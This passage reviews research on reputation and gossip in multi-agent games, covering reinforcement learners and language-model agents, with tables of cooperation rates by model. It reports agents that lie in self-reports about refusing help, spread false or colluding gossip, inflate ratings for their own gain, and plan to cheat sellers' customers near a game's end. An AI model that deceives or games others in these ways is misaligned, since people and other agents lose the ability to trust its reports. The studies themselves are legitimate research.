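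The models don't have to be perfect, but their errors can accumulate. In one test, the learner consistently earned about one point more per interaction in its simulated games than in the real ones. It still improved in the real game, because a model that overestimates the total score can still correctly predict which change would raise it.

### One learner in a settled community

In the main test, the learner played with two agents that followed fixed rules. The first always refused to give. The second gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were both high. If the learner had a perfect reputation, the second agent gave about half the maximum when its own reputation was 0 and 99% of the maximum when it was 1. The learner therefore had to both earn praise by giving to the second agent and encourage that agent by praising it.

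Lin and colleagues' benchmark for full cooperation was 2.25 points per interaction, with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1. The learner averaged 2.225 points, 99% of that benchmark, and in all 20 runs it learned to discriminate in both its giving and its ratings. Three standard methods reached 69% to 80% of the benchmark and ended up treating everyone alike in every run. In larger groups of up to 30 members, half of them cooperators, the learner's payoff stayed between 1.90 and 2.32.

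The learner could meet the same partner repeatedly, so some of its success came from direct reciprocity. When each agent met every other agent only once in each role, the setting that best isolates indirect reciprocity, the learner's payoff fell to about 80% of the benchmark. It usually still learned to use reputations to decide whom to help, but in all seven runs it gave everyone the same rating, so it did not learn how to judge.

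A learner that does discriminate still judges for its own benefit. In another test, the other agents gave according to their partner's reputation and rated donors by how much they gave. The learner gave by the same rule and could change only its ratings. It learned to rate everyone as highly as possible, regardless of what they had done, because higher reputations made everyone more generous, including towards the learner. A fisher on the lake who reasoned this way would praise Viktor as warmly as Marta.

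Lin and colleagues looked for the best response to an established population, and all these results concern a single learner among agents with fixed rules. Marta could use the method if she moved to a lake with settled customs. But if her neighbours were also learning, her model of Jonas would describe how he used to judge, and her attempts to win his praise would change how he judges.

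## Language-model agents that gossip

Lin and colleagues' learner had to learn from experience whether a rating of 1 was praise or blame. An agent built on a language model has already learned what praise is from training text full of people praising, blaming and gossiping about one another. This makes it easier to set up a reputation system for such agents, but harder to show that the judgements in it taught them anything.

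### Five tones of gossip

Zhu and colleagues had language-model agents play the donation game. The donor is the actor and the recipient is the witness. After the donor decides, the recipient writes a short public message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. The other agents are the audience, who see the message but not the donor's decision. Every message goes into a permanent log that all the agents can read. Each agent also records its own encounters and its reflections on them.

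In the main tests, nine agents played 36 rounds. Each pair met only once, so nobody could repay a partner directly. Each agent was a donor four times and a recipient four times. Helping took 1 point from the donor and gave the recipient 5. The instructions described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and labelled the two options "cooperate" and "defect". They also included a warning that the recipient's message might affect how others treated the donor later, and a method for checking whether a strategy is an equilibrium.

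### Why the last round matters

Zhu and colleagues proved four results about selfish agents in this game:

| Is there a known last round? | What other agents learn about an act | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Everything | No |
| No | Nothing | No |
| No | Everything | Yes, if agents are patient enough |
| No | What the recipient announces | Yes, if agents are patient enough |

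If agents know which round is last, helping in that round can't earn them anything later, which removes the reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the first. If acts stay secret, helping can't improve the donor's prospects. "Patient enough" means, as before, that the discount factor is at least *c*/*b*, which is 0.2 here.

In the last case, the recipient also needs a reason to tell the truth. The proof shows only that she has no reason to lie, since her messages don't affect how others treat her. She would have a reason to lie if she could gain from a rival's disgrace.

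Everyone refusing to give is an equilibrium in all four cases, because praise does not benefit a donor if nobody acts on it. So the proofs show that cooperation can last, but not that agents will reach it.

Language-model agents seem to notice when a game is about to end. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated an online market. In the version that relied on reputation alone, every seller planned to cheat near the end, but only 16% showed signs of planning to exploit delays in the reputation system.

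### What eight models did

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, four of which they classed as chat models and four as reasoning models. These are the shares of rounds in which donors helped:

| Model | Type | No known end, no gossip | No known end, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% | 96% |
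| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | Reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model when the game had no known end. The "endless" games also stopped after 36 rounds, so the last two columns differ only in what the agents were told about the ending. Each figure is an average of five runs, and some are imprecise (Qwen3's 69%, for example, has a standard error of 24 points).

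Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning makes models more responsive to incentives, rather than less cooperative, as earlier research had suggested. With gossip and no known end to the interaction, chat models cooperated 87% of the time and reasoning models 85%. With a known end, chat models averaged 38% and reasoning models less than 1%.

But the 38% comes entirely from GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 4. The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on and the same model with thinking off, and both versions refused to help every time when the end was known. They differed more when the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.1, too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium. The model still helped 27% of the time with thinking off, but never with thinking on. Kimi-K2, supposedly a reasoning model, helped 52% of the time. Reasoning may make a model more strategic, but the difference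 between the two groups depends heavily on which models are in them.

Removing the explanation of equilibria from the instructions also changed how much some models cooperated. Cooperation rose from 60% to 91% in Gemini but fell from 94% to 58% in LLaMA 4 and from 73% to 46% in Kimi-K2. The other models changed little.

### Reviews in a market

Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers chose between high and low quality, and buyers could choose an expensive customised product, a cheap standard one or nothing. In some versions, buyers then reviewed the sellers publicly.

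With DeepSeek-V3.1 thinking, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99%, and the share of customised purchases from 8% to 95%. With o4-mini, sellers chose high quality 82% of the time without reviews and 83% with them, but customised purchases still rose from 27% to 72%. Here the reviews seem mainly to have made buyers confident enough to spend more on sellers who were already behaving well.

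Reputation did less in another simulation, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), where experts sold treatments to customers who could not easily judge what they needed. Among experts instructed to care about total welfare, reputation reduced overcharging and inadequate treatment but increased unnecessary treatment. Repeated dealings hardly restrained dishonest experts, because the customers did not punish them. If Petra tells Ines that Ines's boat needs a new keel, Ines may praise Petra's thorough work without learning that the old keel was sound.

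### False and colluding gossip

Zhu and colleagues' agents could make false statements when they gossiped. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused to help, and a Qwen3 agent condemned a donor that had helped. Agents often continued to cooperate despite such errors.

The researchers also planted a greedy agent that always refused to help and never gossiped. The others helped it less as reports of its refusals accumulated. Since no pair met twice, each new partner must have relied on the log. In another test, two planted agents always refused to help, praised each other and made false accusations against everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than this pair. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents checking the reports against their own experience. An agent refused by one of the pair has good reason to doubt that partner's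 reports about others.

Cooperation was less robust when donors could also report on themselves:

| Model | Helped, without self-reports | Helped, with self-reports | Self-reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
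| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation in most models. But in three of the eight, cooperation collapsed once donors could give their own accounts, even though recipients could still contradict them. LLaMA 4 agents helped 15% of the time and told the truth 15% of the time, as we would expect if they lied about every refusal. They gained little from this because, with nearly everyone refusing to help, there was hardly any help to receive.

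### Labels instead of words

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the wording of gossip matters by replacing each message with a single digit, 0 or 1. In one version, they didn't explain the digits to the agents. In the other, they told all the agents that 1 was positive and 0 was negative.

| Model | Unexplained digit | Explained digit | Verbal gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 87% | 100% | 94% |
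| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26% | 47% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 10% | 81% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 99% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 3% | 56% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19% | 36% | 69% |
| Average | 43% | 77% | 86% |

Explaining what the digits meant closed about four-fifths of the gap between unexplained digits and verbal gossip. Much of the advantage of words therefore comes from everyone already knowing what they mean and knowing that the others know. In one example, an o4-mini donor refused to help because no convention guaranteed that a good label would bring any benefit. The recipient then rated the refusal 0, as the convention would have required. The two agents may have had the same meaning in mind, but the donor could not be sure of that.

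Zhu and colleagues conclude that digits can't fully replace verbal gossip, because four of the eight models cooperated less with explained digits than with verbal gossip. This evidence is weak, since none of the four differences is much larger than its standard error, and the other four models cooperated about as much or slightly more with digits.

The remaining advantage, if it is real, could come entirely from the extra detail in messages, so it doesn't show that evaluative language teaches norms. A message can include what the donor did, whether it was right, why, and how others should treat the donor in future. If Marta refuses to help Viktor, a score of 0 makes her look like any other defector, but a message can add that Viktor never helps anyone.

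The experiment has no version in which recipients write plain factual reports. If a report such as "Marta refused Viktor, who had refused three others" worked as well as praise or criticism, the detail in the messages would be the more likely explanation for their effect. If evaluative messages worked better, the evaluation would have some effect of its own, though it might work by threatening agents with how they will be treated later rather than by teaching them what is right.

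### Altruists and private gossip

Zhu and colleagues told all their agents to be selfish, whereas Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, told ten of their 20 agents to be altruistic and the other ten to be self-interested. Their system, RepuNet, is also closer to everyday gossip. An agent describes each partner's reputation in words and gives it a score from −1 to 1. It can then gossip to a listener of its choice, who rates how credible the story is. Agents also decide whom to stay connected to.

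The researchers tested the system with GPT-4o mini in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving scheme and an investment game, and removed parts of it to see what mattered:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In RepuNet, gossip added only two to four points once agents kept track of reputations. These agents could meet the same partners again and judge them from experience, so the result doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' findings.

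The altruists alone did not sustain cooperation, which fell to 9% in the Prisoner's Dilemma without the system. But when agents can choose partners, the cooperation rate may rise because altruists interact more with each other, even if no selfish agent behaves better.

About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scheme was positive, whereas people's gossip in Dores Cruz and colleagues' diary study was slightly more often negative than positive. Language models tend to be polite, which may make their gossip less useful as a warning.

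### Cooperation across generations

In an earlier experiment without gossip, Vallinder and Hughes (2024, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*) had groups of 12 agents play a donation game in which the recipient received twice what the donor gave up. The agents did not know how many rounds there would be, so they could not reason backwards from the last one. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this continued for ten generations.

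Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, those running Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement, and those running GPT-4o became less cooperative. Cooperation rose in only three of the five Claude runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation grows only if a group starts with a minimum level of generosity, but five runs are too few to establish that level.

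Donors saw what the recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. When they saw only one step, Claude's progress weakened and Gemini's early gains disappeared. This suggests that it helps to know whom someone refused, as second-order assessment rules require, though agents with the longer record also had more information about the group in general.

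The three designs differ in ways that matter for comparing them:

| Design | Built-in altruists? | What an agent can find out about others |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | No | Its own encounters and every public message |
| RepuNet | Yes, half the agents | Its own encounters and what others choose to tell it |
| Vallinder and Hughes | No | An accurate record of up to three linked acts |

None of them gives everyone a full record of conduct. Zhu and colleagues criticise Vallinder and Hughes for relying on central access to other agents' interactions, but their own log is also a central archive, though it records judgements rather than acts.

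It is also unclear how much Claude's groups learned from selection. Newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so the model may simply have made strategies more generous each time it rewrote them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this by adding a neutral condition, in which strategies pass from one generation to the next without selection.

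### Votes on a social network for agents

These experiments all used small, closed groups. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a public social network where AI agents post, comment and vote on one another's contributions. Two studies of it have conflicting findings on whether votes affect what agents do.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that upvotes and comments had a negligible effect on the content of an agent's later posts, compared with chance. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that they respond strongly to social rewards. Popular agents made more than half of their posts after their most upvoted one, and those later posts fitted their stated personas less well.

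Feng and colleagues' evidence is weaker than it sounds. If an agent writes ten posts and the third does best, 70% of its posts come afterwards, whether or not the votes encouraged it. A share above half may therefore mean only that the most popular posts tended to come early. That would be unsurprising, since Li and colleagues found that the number of agents posting peaked during the site's initial expansion. The drift from personas may also be unrelated to votes, because Feng and colleagues' figures show agents drifting steadily over their first week.

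Moltbook's votes may also carry too little information to teach agents much. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), more than half of posts and 97% of comments received no upvotes, and there were only about six downvotes for every 1,000 upvotes. With so few downvotes, agents can't learn from votes what others object to.

### What the agents already knew

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may cooperate partly because of ideas about reputation and punishment that they absorbed in training. Suppose an agent starts out 98% sure that its community approves of helping. It then reads praise for a helper, which is nine times as likely in a community that approves of helping as in one that doesn't. The agent becomes 99.8% sure, whereas one that started at 50% would rise to 90%. The first agent therefore learns almost nothing about the norm from the praise, though it may learn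 a lot about the helper.

The best result in the main test came from DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on, which helped in every round of every run, including the first. Nobody had praised or blamed anyone by then, so gossip could not have taught the first donors to help. The same model never helped without gossip, so being told that others would talk must have changed its behaviour at the start. The human groups in Simpson and colleagues' experiment also contributed more before anyone had been rated.

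This is good evidence that the prospect of judgement can act as a reward or a threat for such agents. The way the other agents treated the greedy one shows that they also learn about individuals from gossip. But neither result shows that they learn what a community values, because their instructions and training had already made that fairly obvious.

A better test would use a norm that agents could not have guessed. Researchers could give the acts meaningless names and have a community praise one with no obvious merit, much as Vinitsky and colleagues' agents sometimes came to enforce planting blue berries. Some newcomers would read the community's praise and blame, and others would read neutral reports of the same acts. If the first group followed the norm more often, even after learning that nobody would see or discuss what they did, they would have learned something new from the judgements.
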